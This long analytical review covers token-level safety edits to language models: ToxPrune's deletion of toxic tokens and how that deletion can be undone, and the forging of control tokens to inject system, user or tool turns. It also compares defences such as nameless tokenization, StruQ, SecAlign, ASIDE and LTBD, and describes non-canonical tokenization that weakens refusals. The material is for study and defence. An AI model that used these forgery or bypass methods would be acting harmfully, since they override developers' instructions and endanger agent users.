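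The 254 listed words produce 404 tokens, so many of the words must consist of several tokens, and ToxPrune removes every one of these tokens in every context. Lu and Lam acknowledge that harmless words can share them. They describe a whitelist, which exempts chosen entries from deletion, and a paraphrased blacklist, which adds rewordings of the listed words to block more substitutes. Either could matter a good deal in practice, but they report no separate results for them.

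A developer can build the ban into the model file by deleting the token's rows from the embedding table and output matrix, along with the tokenizer merges that produce it. *COMPACT* (2025) uses the same operation to make models smaller, and notes that the pruned model will never generate the deleted tokens. Lu and Lam's results appear to come from the filter at sampling time, since they write that ToxPrune changes only that stage. After the same preceding tokens, both methods give the remaining tokens the same probabilities, but only deletion changes how the model processes an offensive word in a user's message.

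Deletion can also unintentionally damage other words. Suppose a tokenizer makes "class" by merging "cl" and "ass". Without "ass", it can no longer make "class", even though the row for "class" is still in the file, so it reads the word in smaller pieces. *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026) measured this effect in vocabularies trimmed to save memory. The usual method, which keeps only the tokens that occur in a sample of text, split new text differently about 1.9 times as often as the standard check had indicated.

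Singkul's remedy is to keep both parts of every token that stays, which in this example would mean keeping "ass". *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes the opposite approach, deleting only tokens that are not parts of others. Both approaches are harder to use in a safety edit, because a list of offensive words determines which tokens must be deleted.

### Results on two chat models

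Lu and Lam tested ToxPrune on PersonaChat, a collection of small talk in which each speaker has a persona with a few traits. They used the version with the original personas and another in which people had reworded them or made them more general or more specific. GPT-4 rated the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1.

The first model was UnfilteredAI's *NSFW-3B*, which its makers advertise as free of moral and safety constraints. It swears in reply to almost anything. Lu and Lam pruned a quarter of the tokens on their list, then half, then three quarters, then all of them.

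| Share of the token list pruned | Toxicity, original personas | Toxicity, reworded personas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.13 | 0.09 |

These reductions are large for a method that needs no training, and larger than the list's coverage would suggest, since it contained only 72% of the toxic words that NSFW-3B produced. One likely reason is that ToxPrune deletes pieces, so it also blocks unlisted words that contain the same pieces. The model also repeated itself, so one deletion could remove several uses of a toxic word. In one reply about hobbies, for example, it used the same swear word three times.

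Two alternatives hardly helped. In one, the software asked for a rephrased reply when it detected toxic content, and toxicity fell only to 0.87 and 0.81. In the other, GPT-4 rejected toxic replies and the model tried again, up to three times, but more than 80% of cases still ended without a safe reply. Lu and Lam explain that NSFW-3B had to do the rephrasing and retrying itself, so its new replies were as toxic as the first ones. They left out methods that change the weights because these take more resources and don't let users adjust the list later. Their experiments therefore can't show whether deleting tokens works better than safety training.

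Lu and Lam call the second model Llama-3.1-6B, but no official model of that name seems to exist. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) both list versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Lu and Lam may have meant the 8-billion version. They also describe the model as safety-aligned, but they used the base version, and Meta does its alignment training later, to produce the chat models. The model scored 0.00 for toxicity before any pruning, so ToxPrune had no measured toxicity to remove.

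That makes it useful for measuring side effects, because any change in its replies is one. The next table shows BLEU, which measures how much of a reply's wording matches a human reply to the same message, and the ratio of different words to total words.

| Model and personas | BLEU before | BLEU after | Different words before | Different words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-3B, original | 31.9 | 39.2 | 0.250 | 0.345 |
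| NSFW-3B, reworded | 31.1 | 37.9 | 0.261 | 0.376 |
| Llama, original | 53.7 | 49.7 | 0.232 | 0.323 |
| Llama, reworded | 51.6 | 51.8 | 0.241 | 0.342 |

NSFW-3B's replies came closer to the human ones, as expected once the model stopped swearing at people. Llama's score fell four points with the original personas and stayed level with the reworded ones. Most of the loss came from word pairs. The share of pairs that matched the human reply fell from 73.1% to 58.8% with the original personas and rose slightly with the reworded ones. It is unclear why the wording of a persona should matter that much.

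Lu and Lam present the greater variety of words as an improvement. They suggest that ToxPrune blocks some frequent pieces that toxic and harmless words share, which pushes the model towards rarer choices. If so, the list affects many ordinary words. A model that has to avoid common pieces will use a wider variety of words, whether or not they are better. Human raters preferred Llama's replies with pruning to those without it in only 51% to 55% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and the difference was statistically significant only for informativeness.

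The quality scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. BLEU combines the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match the human replies, then lowers the result if the model's replies are too short. For the untreated NSFW-3B, the four shares combine to 31.9, exactly the reported BLEU, so its replies were at least as long as the human ones. Since 75% of their words matched, they should also have covered most of the words in the human replies. Yet ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap in both directions, was only 13.1 out of 100. Comparing each reply with several human ones could have raised BLEU. Otherwise, one of the two scores is probably wrong, and small differences in either deserve little weight.

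### A judge that counts swear words

The fall in toxicity is too large to be noise, but it partly reflects how GPT-4 did the rating. Lu and Lam instructed it to count dirty words as toxic even in harmless use. Under that rule, "They're a great team" with a swear word before "great" is a toxic reply, and removing the swear word makes it safe. Since ToxPrune deletes the words that GPT-4 was told to count, a good score was almost guaranteed unless the model used other spellings. The word filter on GPT-2 reduced toxicity far less, but its scorer also counted insults and threats in clean language.

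Three annotators with a background in linguistics provided some independent evidence by comparing replies to 200 randomly chosen messages. They found the untreated NSFW-3B more toxic in 78% of comparisons and the pruned version in 22%. Some of the 22% were probably ties, which the raters could declare when both replies were toxic or both were clean. The Llama comparison came out at exactly 50 to 50, which suggests that ties were split evenly between the two models. The raters also found the pruned NSFW-3B more appropriate, engaging and human-like in more than three quarters of comparisons. Most people would probably prefer a chatbot that swears less, so this result is weak evidence about hostility that contains no swear words.

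One example in the paper seems to show the method failing. A user mentions exercising every day to lose weight. The untreated model answers politely, while the pruned one swears and calls the user a moron. Lu and Lam put a tick beside the second answer, their sign for a reply without toxic content, so they may have swapped the two rows by accident. If the rows are right, the pruned model wrote the swear word even though its usual tokens had been removed. The word is printed with an asterisk in place of a letter, which could be Lu and Lam's censorship or the model's own spelling.

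It is also unclear which tokens NSFW-3B lost. The 404 tokens come from Llama-3.1's tokenizer, but NSFW-3B has the StableLM architecture, according to the page for a converted copy of the model, *x383494/NSFW-3B-Q4_K_M-GGUF*. Stability AI built StableLM with the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-NeoX, which has different entries and splits words differently. Lu and Lam presumably split their list again for NSFW-3B, since the ban clearly worked, but then the number of deleted tokens was probably not 404.

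### Spelling without the deleted tokens

Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so each token can carry at most 16.97 bits. Deleting 404 entries lowers that maximum by 0.0046 bits. A 100-token reply, which can carry up to about 1,697 bits, loses less than half a bit. In GPT-NeoX's smaller vocabulary of 50,432 entries, deleting the same number would lower the maximum by 0.012 bits per token.

Much larger deletions don't limit what text a model can express. In one test, Singkul cut the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models down to what Thai and English need, which removed 35% of its entries. The smaller tokenizer could still encode and decode Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese text without error, though it needed 3.6 to 7.2 times as many tokens. Both Singkul and *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* deliberately keep the smallest units so that deleted words can still be spelled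 out.

Singkul also tested how trimming affects the models, using six small ones with 270 million to 3 billion parameters. In the settings that passed a check on how much new text the tokenizer would split differently, the method removed a median of 89.7% of all rows, and the models' predictions, measured in bits per character, got worse by at most 2%. Where the tokenizer split more text differently, predictions got worse by about 2.5% for each percent of affected tokens. The tests used ordinary text in the languages each model had to keep, so they don't measure how well a model writes in a language whose tokens are gone.

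Although a model may be able to spell out a deleted word, NSFW-3B seems to have done so rarely in Lu and Lam's small-talk test, or its toxicity would have stayed high. But the test messages, from PersonaChat, are friendly remarks about bands and pets, and nobody in them is trying to get the model to swear. Lu and Lam did not test an adaptive attacker, meaning someone who knows about the ban and changes the request to get round it. Such an attacker could ask for another spelling, a foreign word or a cruel sentence in polite vocabulary. Lu and Lam's claim about prompt attacks is correct for the deleted tokens, which no prompt can bring back, but it does not extend to everything those tokens were used to express.

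### Rebuilding missing tokens

NSFW-3B and the Llama models are free to download, so anyone can still use the originals even after tokens are deleted from a copy. Lu and Lam's claim makes more sense for a developer who releases only the pruned version. Even then, research on moving models to new tokenizers suggests that others could work out the missing rows.

In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) gave a model a tokenizer it had never used. Because the model's embedding table has no rows for the new tokens, they trained a second network that takes the pieces into which the old tokenizer splits a new token and predicts a single vector for the whole token. When they moved Mistral-7B to GPT-2's tokenizer, its average score on five English benchmarks fell from 76.9 to 73.0. Further training on about 800 million tokens raised it to 74.9.

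The second network, trained only on the base version of Mistral, also worked on a version fine-tuned for chat, though the chat model's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 6.56 out of 10. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute the transfer to how little fine-tuning changes the token vectors. The two versions' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 98.6%, where 100% means they point in the same direction. So if a developer fine-tunes a public model and then deletes some of its token vectors, the public model probably still contains near copies of them.

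Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, produce vectors for missing tokens without a second network. They express each missing token as a weighted sum of tokens that two models share, calculating the weights in the model that has the token and using them to produce a vector for the model that lacks it. They gave Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, the vocabulary of Llama 3, about 54% of which overlapped. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.5% to 62.2%. When all the missing tokens received a vector of zeros instead, the score was still 58.5%, which shows that much of the model's knowledge is stored outside these vectors.

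Arithmetic scores fell far more, from 55.9% to 14.6% on a set of school mathematics problems. Goddard and Fernandes Neto think this happened because Mistral NeMo reads numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama 3 has separate tokens for groups of up to three digits, which sums of other tokens cannot properly replace. In a transfer between two models that both read single digits, the loss was only about 6% of the original score. A rebuilt token can therefore be a poor copy if the model never processed its content in that form. This is unlikely to prevent a deleted swear word from being rebuilt, because the word appeared constantly in the model's training data and probably has several close equivalents among the remaining tokens.

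Neither study tried to restore tokens deleted for safety, but both rebuilt tens of thousands of tokens at once with moderate losses. The claim that the 404 deleted tokens cannot be recovered therefore needs more evidence than Lu and Lam provide. Edits deeper in the network have a similar problem. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), by Duan, Yin and colleagues, examined methods that remove "toxic vectors" from a model's parameters and found that combinations of the remaining, non-toxic vectors can reproduce the removed ones.

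### Safety training in downloadable models

Weight-level alignment has not been very reliable in open models either. *TamperBench* (2026), which presents a set of tests for safeguards against tampering, cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them, so a user may damage the safeguards unintentionally. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models hosted on the companies' own servers, which exposes those models to part of the same problem.

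Deletion should resist this kind of tampering somewhat better in one narrow respect, because fine-tuning adjusts existing rows and cannot by itself restore a deleted one. Fine-tuning can, however, teach the model to work without the deleted token, as further training did for the Qwen3.8 model that Zhang and colleagues had cut to 384 tokens. A ban that exists only in the sampling software is weaker than either safeguard because removing it takes no training.

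The most durable results in open models so far come from filtering the data before a model's main training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this so that its models learned less about biological threats. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore this knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, and fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring it back. The protection was incomplete, because attacks that manipulated the models' internal activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. But an attacker still has to supply most of what a filtered model never learned, whereas a model edited with ToxPrune has already learned how to insult people and can do so again if it finds another way to write the insults.

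## Control tokens that user text cannot produce

A control token marks who is speaking. During training, the model learned to link that role to the token's identifier, the number that selects its vector. If the tokenizer never converts user text into that identifier, users can't reproduce the token by spelling it out. This makes control tokens an unusually good case for an interface edit. Removing the token for a swear word is less effective, because the model can still spell the word with other tokens and the reader sees the same insult. Even with control tokens, the protection is limited because models also infer who is speaking from how the text looks.

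### How a conversation becomes one sequence

Applications store a conversation with a chat model as a list of messages. Each message has a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the user's messages, "assistant" for the model's replies, and often "tool" for material such as web pages and search results. A chat template, which comes with the model, joins these messages into one sequence of tokens for the model to continue.

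Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives an example with a system message containing an instruction to talk like a pirate, and a user message asking how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts a control token before each message to open a system or user turn, and another after it to end the turn. It then adds a token that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last token, the model might continue the user's message instead of answering it.

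Developers of open models publish the spellings of their control tokens. A typical tokenizer searches the whole prompt for these spellings, including text from untrusted sources, before it splits the rest into ordinary tokens. A web page that contains the spellings can therefore introduce control tokens that end the current turn and open a system turn the model cannot distinguish from a real one. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions to the model in text that it should only process.

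The flaw of mixing control signals with user input is older than language models. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares it to early payphones, which signaled the end of a call with a 2,600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, so callers could blow it into the handset and phone for free. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had the same problem with commands hidden in search terms, and the best remedy was also to send commands and data separately.

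Control tokens can cause trouble even without an attacker. Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby*, describes asking GPT-4 for code involving a tokenizer and getting a passage about obesity. GPT-4 had written the end-of-document control token and then apparently started a new document.

### Identifier and appearance

*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gives an example from Microsoft's model Phi-3-mini. By default, the model's tokenizer converts the text of the assistant-turn marker into one token, 32001. With the split_special_tokens option, it converts the same text into six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. Both sequences decode to the same text, so they would look the same in a log of the conversation. But only 32001 selects the vector that appeared at the start of every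 real assistant turn in training.

Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that the company's first tokenizer encoded its markers as ordinary text, which let users insert them. Later versions introduced control tokens that were supposed to exist only as identifiers, so that user text could not produce them. The software wrote these identifiers directly around the encoded user text. In the experiments described below, however, the standard tokenizer of the company's Ministral-3-8B still converted the tokens' public spellings into control tokens.

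### Nameless tokenization

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, published in September, state the requirement as a condition. Let C be the set of control identifiers that the template uses, and let E(t) be the identifiers that the encoder produces from a text t. User text cannot forge a control token if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

The condition requires that the two sets share no element, whatever an attacker writes. In the Phi-3 example, C includes 32001, and the default encoder violates the condition when t is the marker's spelling.

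The violation arises because the same encoder processes the template and all other text, so it recognizes control tokens in both. Yang and colleagues use a separate content encoder for the other text, which they make by copying the tokenizer and emptying the table that links special spellings to identifiers. The copy has the same vocabulary and splits ordinary words in the same way. The control tokens keep their identifiers and vectors, but the content encoder cannot turn any text into an identifier that only the table could produce.

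The template still needs those tokens, so a second piece of software writes them without going through text:

1. It runs the template with a placeholder where each message will go.
2. It finds the control markers in the result, all of which must come from the template, and replaces them with their identifiers.
3. It puts the messages back and sends all the remaining text to the content encoder, in the longest possible stretches between control tokens.

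The long stretches matter because a tokenizer may join the end of the template's text to the start of a message, so cutting the text at every message would change the resulting tokens.

A string filter instead searches a message for forbidden spellings and removes them before the tokenizer runs, so it can miss spellings that are not on its list or that its search fails to match. A single pass can also create a forbidden string, since removing "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". StruQ's filter therefore repeats until nothing changes. The tokenizer may also convert unusual characters to plain ones after the filter has run, which can produce a forbidden spelling. The content encoder needs no list, because the condition holds even for texts that nobody has thought of.

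Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variations of control markers by changing capitalization, spacing and character forms. Without a defense, 27.3% of them produced a control token. Filters and nameless tokenization each blocked all of these, but filters have to be tested again for each tokenizer.

The guarantee also does not cover applications that let outsiders submit token IDs directly, and it does not block instructions written in plain English.

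### An audit of 256 tokenizers

To see how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public site. They excluded 120 without a chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the publisher's own code. In all of the remaining 256, text in a user message could produce a control token. The standard function for applying a chat template, which Willison had hoped would prevent this, did so for only one of the 256.

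With split_special_tokens switched on, as is usually advised, user text could still forge control tokens in 56.6% of the tokenizers. The option splits only tokens that the publisher has marked as special, and many publishers leave some control tokens unmarked. In Qwen3.8-27B, six of the eight control tokens are unmarked. Of the 59 Qwen tokenizers, 84.7% were still forgeable with the option on, compared with none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

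The tokens that the option misses are mostly the ones that mark tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. This matters because tool results are where an AI agent reads text from strangers. Another survey, *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), found much the same in the 400 most downloaded chat models, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves the tool markers intact.

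### The cost of filtering

People sometimes have good reasons to write about control tokens. On a forum for users of Sourcegraph's coding tools, krzysztop asked in *Disallowed special token found* how to work on a repository about language models when the assistant rejected files containing these tokens. Someone replied that the block was deliberate, to prevent prompt injection.

Yang and colleagues measured this drawback with 200 questions about blocks of text that contained a model's own markers. The model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or replace each with the word "redacted". They compared nameless tokenization with three filters. One deleted the markers, another replaced them with a placeholder ("masking"), and the third rewrote them in similar-looking characters ("escaping"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five open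 models.

| Treatment | Copy | Name first | Count | Redact | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Deleting | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

The untreated models did badly partly because copying a marker means writing a control token that ends the reply. A filter removes the original spelling, so no model can copy it. Nameless tokenization keeps every character, but the models still made many mistakes in counting and redacting, and masking did better at redaction.

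On ordinary tasks without markers, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method, so the difference in accuracy (88.9% against 89.1%) comes from small variations between runs of one model. The 200 questions are artificial, so they show that filters destroy this kind of text but not how often people need it. StruQ's filter affects more people because it also deletes double hash marks, which many documents use for headings.

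### Forged turns with a plain system message

The attack experiments used the same five models on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. The system message only described the task. Each text ended with the same harmless but unwanted instruction to drop the task and print a fixed string. Only what came before the instruction varied. The figures are the percentage of attempts in which the string appeared.

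| What precedes the instruction | No defense | Deleting | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled lookalike of a turn marker | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

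Nameless tokenization always keeps user text from producing the control token, but it hardly stops the forged user turn, which the model still follows in 92.8% of cases. A lookalike marker that never had a control identifier works just as well. Yang and colleagues attribute 30.4 percentage points of the attack's success to the marker's appearance, which raises the rate from 62.4% to 92.8%, and only 7.1 points to its identifier. Deleting the markers worked better against this attack because it removes their text as well as their identifiers.

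The 7.1 points probably understate the effect the identifier can have, because the models obeyed 92.8% of the time on average with the appearance alone, leaving room for a gain of only 7.2 points. Four of the five models obeyed at least 98% of the time without the identifier. For the fifth, Ministral-3-8B, the identifier raised the rate from 67.2% to 100%, a gain of 32.8 points. With a second, differently worded instruction, however, the identifier made no difference on Ministral and slightly reduced the average, so its effect also depends on what the attacker asks for.

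The average success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, though models differed greatly. It rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma-4-31B, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. Yang and colleagues point out that without the control tokens, the forged text stays inside the message that the model is answering. With them, the instruction sits in a separate, earlier turn, where some models may give it less weight. The three filters also raised the average, so the increase is a drawback of closing the channel in general.

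In a demonstration, 24 retrieved documents each contained text meant to open a new system turn. Qwen3.8-27B followed the instructions in all 24 under standard tokenization, but in only one under nameless tokenization.

Forged tool results gave the best outcome in the table, but the average covers only two models because the other three templates have no tool role. Ministral almost never followed a forged tool result in either condition, so the whole improvement comes from Qwen3.8-27B, where the attack success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%.

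### When the system message defends itself

Yang and colleagues then told the models to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The identifier had a much larger effect with this prompt. The table shows the success rates of three versions of the attack, in percent.

| Model | Instruction alone | Forged user turn, no defense | Forged user turn, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|
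| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly every plain instruction, but a forged turn still succeeded almost every time. Apparently the models applied the warning to the user's message and treated the forged turn as separate from it. Nameless tokenization removed half to three quarters of these successes. Averaged over the five models, it reduced the forged turn's success rate from 70% to 43%, compared with 34% for the instruction alone. So with a defensive system message, the identifier adds about 27 points and the appearance about 10, roughly the reverse of the earlier result. Neither the warning nor nameless tokenization had any effect on gpt-oss-20b.

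Filters did about as well as nameless tokenization against the forged user turn in this setting. Deleting the markers brought the average down to about 42%, and masking them brought it down to 38%. But nameless tokenization clearly beat deletion against forged tool results on Qwen3.8-27B, where it cut the attack's success rate from 53.4% to 0.7% and deletion cut it only to 51.0%. The results for the defensive message do not include forged system turns, the attack that nameless tokenization had made worse.

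### How much authority the identifier carries

Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect of the token identifier more strictly, in tests where an agent reads a malicious tool result. They kept the text identical and changed only whether its markers reached the model as control tokens or ordinary ones. Splitting a marker also lengthens the sequence, which could itself affect the model, so they split harmless text in the comparison version to add the same number of tokens.

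Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens reduced the attack's success by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. The reduction was only 8 points on Qwen3-8B, because that model recognized the forged turn from its text while reasoning, and it grew to 50 points when the reasoning was suppressed. An earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B had found no effect, but the model already chose the attacker's tool with a probability close to 100%. A similar ceiling limits the 7.1 points in Yang and colleagues' table. In agents, then, a forged turn often gets most of its influence from the marker's token identifier.

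Zhan and colleagues also bypassed the guarantee. A control token's authority comes from its vector, and some ordinary tokens have similar vectors. On Llama-3.1, the vector of the nearest ordinary token was enough to restore the attack, and an attacker who searched for such neighbors found them in three of the four model families. The condition E(t) ∩ C = ∅ still holds in these cases because it excludes only the control identifiers, not other identifiers that the model treats in nearly the same way.

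The appearance of text also affects which role a model assigns to it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the role assigned to each token from a model's internal activations. The training texts were identical except for their role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effects. The researchers then marked real user messages as tool output. In four models, the classifiers still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and never gave the tool role more than 20%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifiers rated the injected text least likely to be a user's, and 70% when they rated it most likely.

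This explains why text that imitates a turn boundary succeeds without any control token. It also limits what a tokenizer can achieve, because no encoder changes a message's style. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space without enforcing a separation between them.

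### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ combines control tokens and a filter with fine-tuning of the model's weights. Its developers trained models on ordinary tasks and left half of them unchanged. In the other half, whenever a task included data, they added an instruction to that data, sometimes after a fake turn boundary, and trained the models to ignore it. This taught the models to follow instructions only in the part of the prompt reserved for them.

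Forged turns with the real markers succeeded 96% of the time against the untreated Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and never after StruQ. The success rate of forged turns with slightly altered markers fell from 96% to 1%. The same kind of lookalike worked 93% of the time under nameless tokenization, so training blocks most of the lookalikes that the tokenizer lets through. Quality on a general test rose by 0.4 points for Llama and fell by 1.3 for Mistral. StruQ was weakest against adversarial token sequences, in which software uses the model's gradients to search for a string to append to the injected instruction. These attacks still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral, down from 97% and 99%.

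*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to the training target. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model a wrong one. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L possible answers of length L, so making one more likely hardly affects most of the others. SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimization, with the answer to the real task as the better response and the answer to the injected instruction as the worse one. The strongest optimized attacks on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 89% and 97% of the time without a defense, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign, which did not reduce general quality.

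Those low rates were measured against particular attacks and are not guaranteed to hold against others. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks, tailored to the models' architecture, that break fine-tuned defenses of this type.

Other methods mark every token of the data, not just those at its edges. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector to each token's embedding according to the token's level of authority. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to use the difference. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing an attacker writes can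 change a token's role.

ASIDE needed no examples of attacks in training. Averaged over six models, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on a test with instructions hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on StruQ's type of attack. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words unrotated embeddings, the model obeyed them almost twice as often, so the rotation provides part of the protection. They tested only single-turn conversations.

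Yang and colleagues compared these methods using three published models that share a base model and fine-tuning data and differ only in how they separate instructions from data. Each cell shows the percentage for standard tokenization first, then the percentage for nameless tokenization.

| Measure | No separation | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 86.1 / 86.1 | 85.1 / 85.5 | 74.7 / 74.7 |
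| Success, instruction alone | 7.4 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 15.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Success, lookalike | 74.0 / 74.0 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Success, forged user turn | 61.1 / 60.8 | 26.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Success, forged system turn | 98.0 / 66.6 | 20.6 / 63.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

ASIDE stopped nearly all attacks, including the lookalikes, so nameless tokenization had nothing left to improve. It also lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. Zverev and colleagues had reported little or no loss, but they measured general instruction-following, whereas these tasks required short, exact answers about a text. It is hard to tell from one comparison whether the loss comes from the method or from this particular model.

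Combining defenses can make some attacks more successful. Adding nameless tokenization to segment embeddings nearly eliminated forged user turns but tripled the success of forged system turns.

### Four trained delimiters

It may be possible to get much of this benefit without changing the model's existing parameters. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds four tokens to the vocabulary to mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data, and trains only the vectors of these tokens. The training rewards the answer that the original model gives without an attack and penalizes the one it gives under attack.

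On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest of three handwritten attacks succeeded 74.5% of the time without a defense and never with the four tokens. On a broader test, the tokens reduced the success rate from 75.0% to 2.0%, while StruQ reduced it to 0.2% and SecAlign to 2.7%. The tokens also preserved answer quality better than StruQ and SecAlign did. The model's answers beat those of a reference model 31.0% of the time with the tokens, compared with 31.4% without a defense, 28.2% with StruQ and 27.5% with SecAlign.

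The defense depended on where the tokens were placed. In a simpler version of the training, the attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time when all four tokens were at the start of the prompt and 0.5% when they were at the boundaries. The evaluation does not include optimized attacks, which were the ones that got through StruQ, so the comparison with SecAlign is incomplete.

Zhao and colleagues tested forged copies of their delimiters, which succeeded at most 0.48% of the time. The training had included the same patterns, so this was an easier test than a new kind of forgery would be. The researchers say the protection comes from the vectors at the real boundaries, not from the delimiters' text. This explanation requires the tokenizer to encode a forged delimiter as ordinary text, which is guaranteed with a nameless tokenizer but not with a standard one.

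## The same text split into different tokens

Some non-canonical tokenizations of a harmful request make a model less likely to refuse it, even though the text is identical. Developers can prevent such token sequences from reaching the model, which is an interface edit, or train the model to treat all tokenizations of a text alike.

### Nine ways to write "revolution"

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the word "revolution" as an example. Suppose a vocabulary contains the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization is the single token "revolution". Without that token, "re", "ol" and "ution" can each be written whole or letter by letter, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 more sequences. A text of twenty such words would have 9^20 tokenizations, or about 12 billion billion.

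Wolf and colleagues measure the distance from the canonical version by depth, the number of extra tokens.

| Tokenization | Tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| revolution | 1 | 0 |
| re, v, ol, ution | 4 | 3 |
| r, e, v, ol, ution | 5 | 4 |
| r, e, v, o, l, u, t, i, o, n | 10 | 9 |

Models still perform well on most of these sequences. *Broken Tokens?* tested chat models on 20 benchmarks and found that they kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance when the text was tokenized randomly and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Performance fell as the tokenization differed more from the canonical one, and stronger models generally lost less. Splitting text into characters improved performance on some tasks, such as manipulating strings.

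Depth is only a rough guide to how much a split will affect a model's predictions. Wolf and colleagues split single tokens at 526 places in twenty sentences and measured how this changed the probability that the model OLMo-2-7B assigned to a given continuation. The typical split lowered that probability by about 10%, and 39% of splits raised it. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a canyon made the continuation 56 times less likely. As they added more splits, up to twenty per sentence, the continuation always became less likely on average, but its probability fell much faster in some sentences than in others.

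### Training on random splits

Researchers have long trained models on varied tokenizations, at first to improve translation. One method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the merges that a tokenizer uses to build words out of characters. Skipping none produces the canonical tokenization, while skipping all of them leaves the text as single characters or bytes.

StochasTok starts from the canonical sequence instead. It picks a token at random, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same text, and repeats. The setting α determines the number of splits, so α = 0.1 means five splits in a text of 50 tokens. StochasTok can't reach every tokenization, because each split needs a pair of tokens from the vocabulary. With the small vocabulary above, it couldn't split "revolution", because no two entries spell the word.

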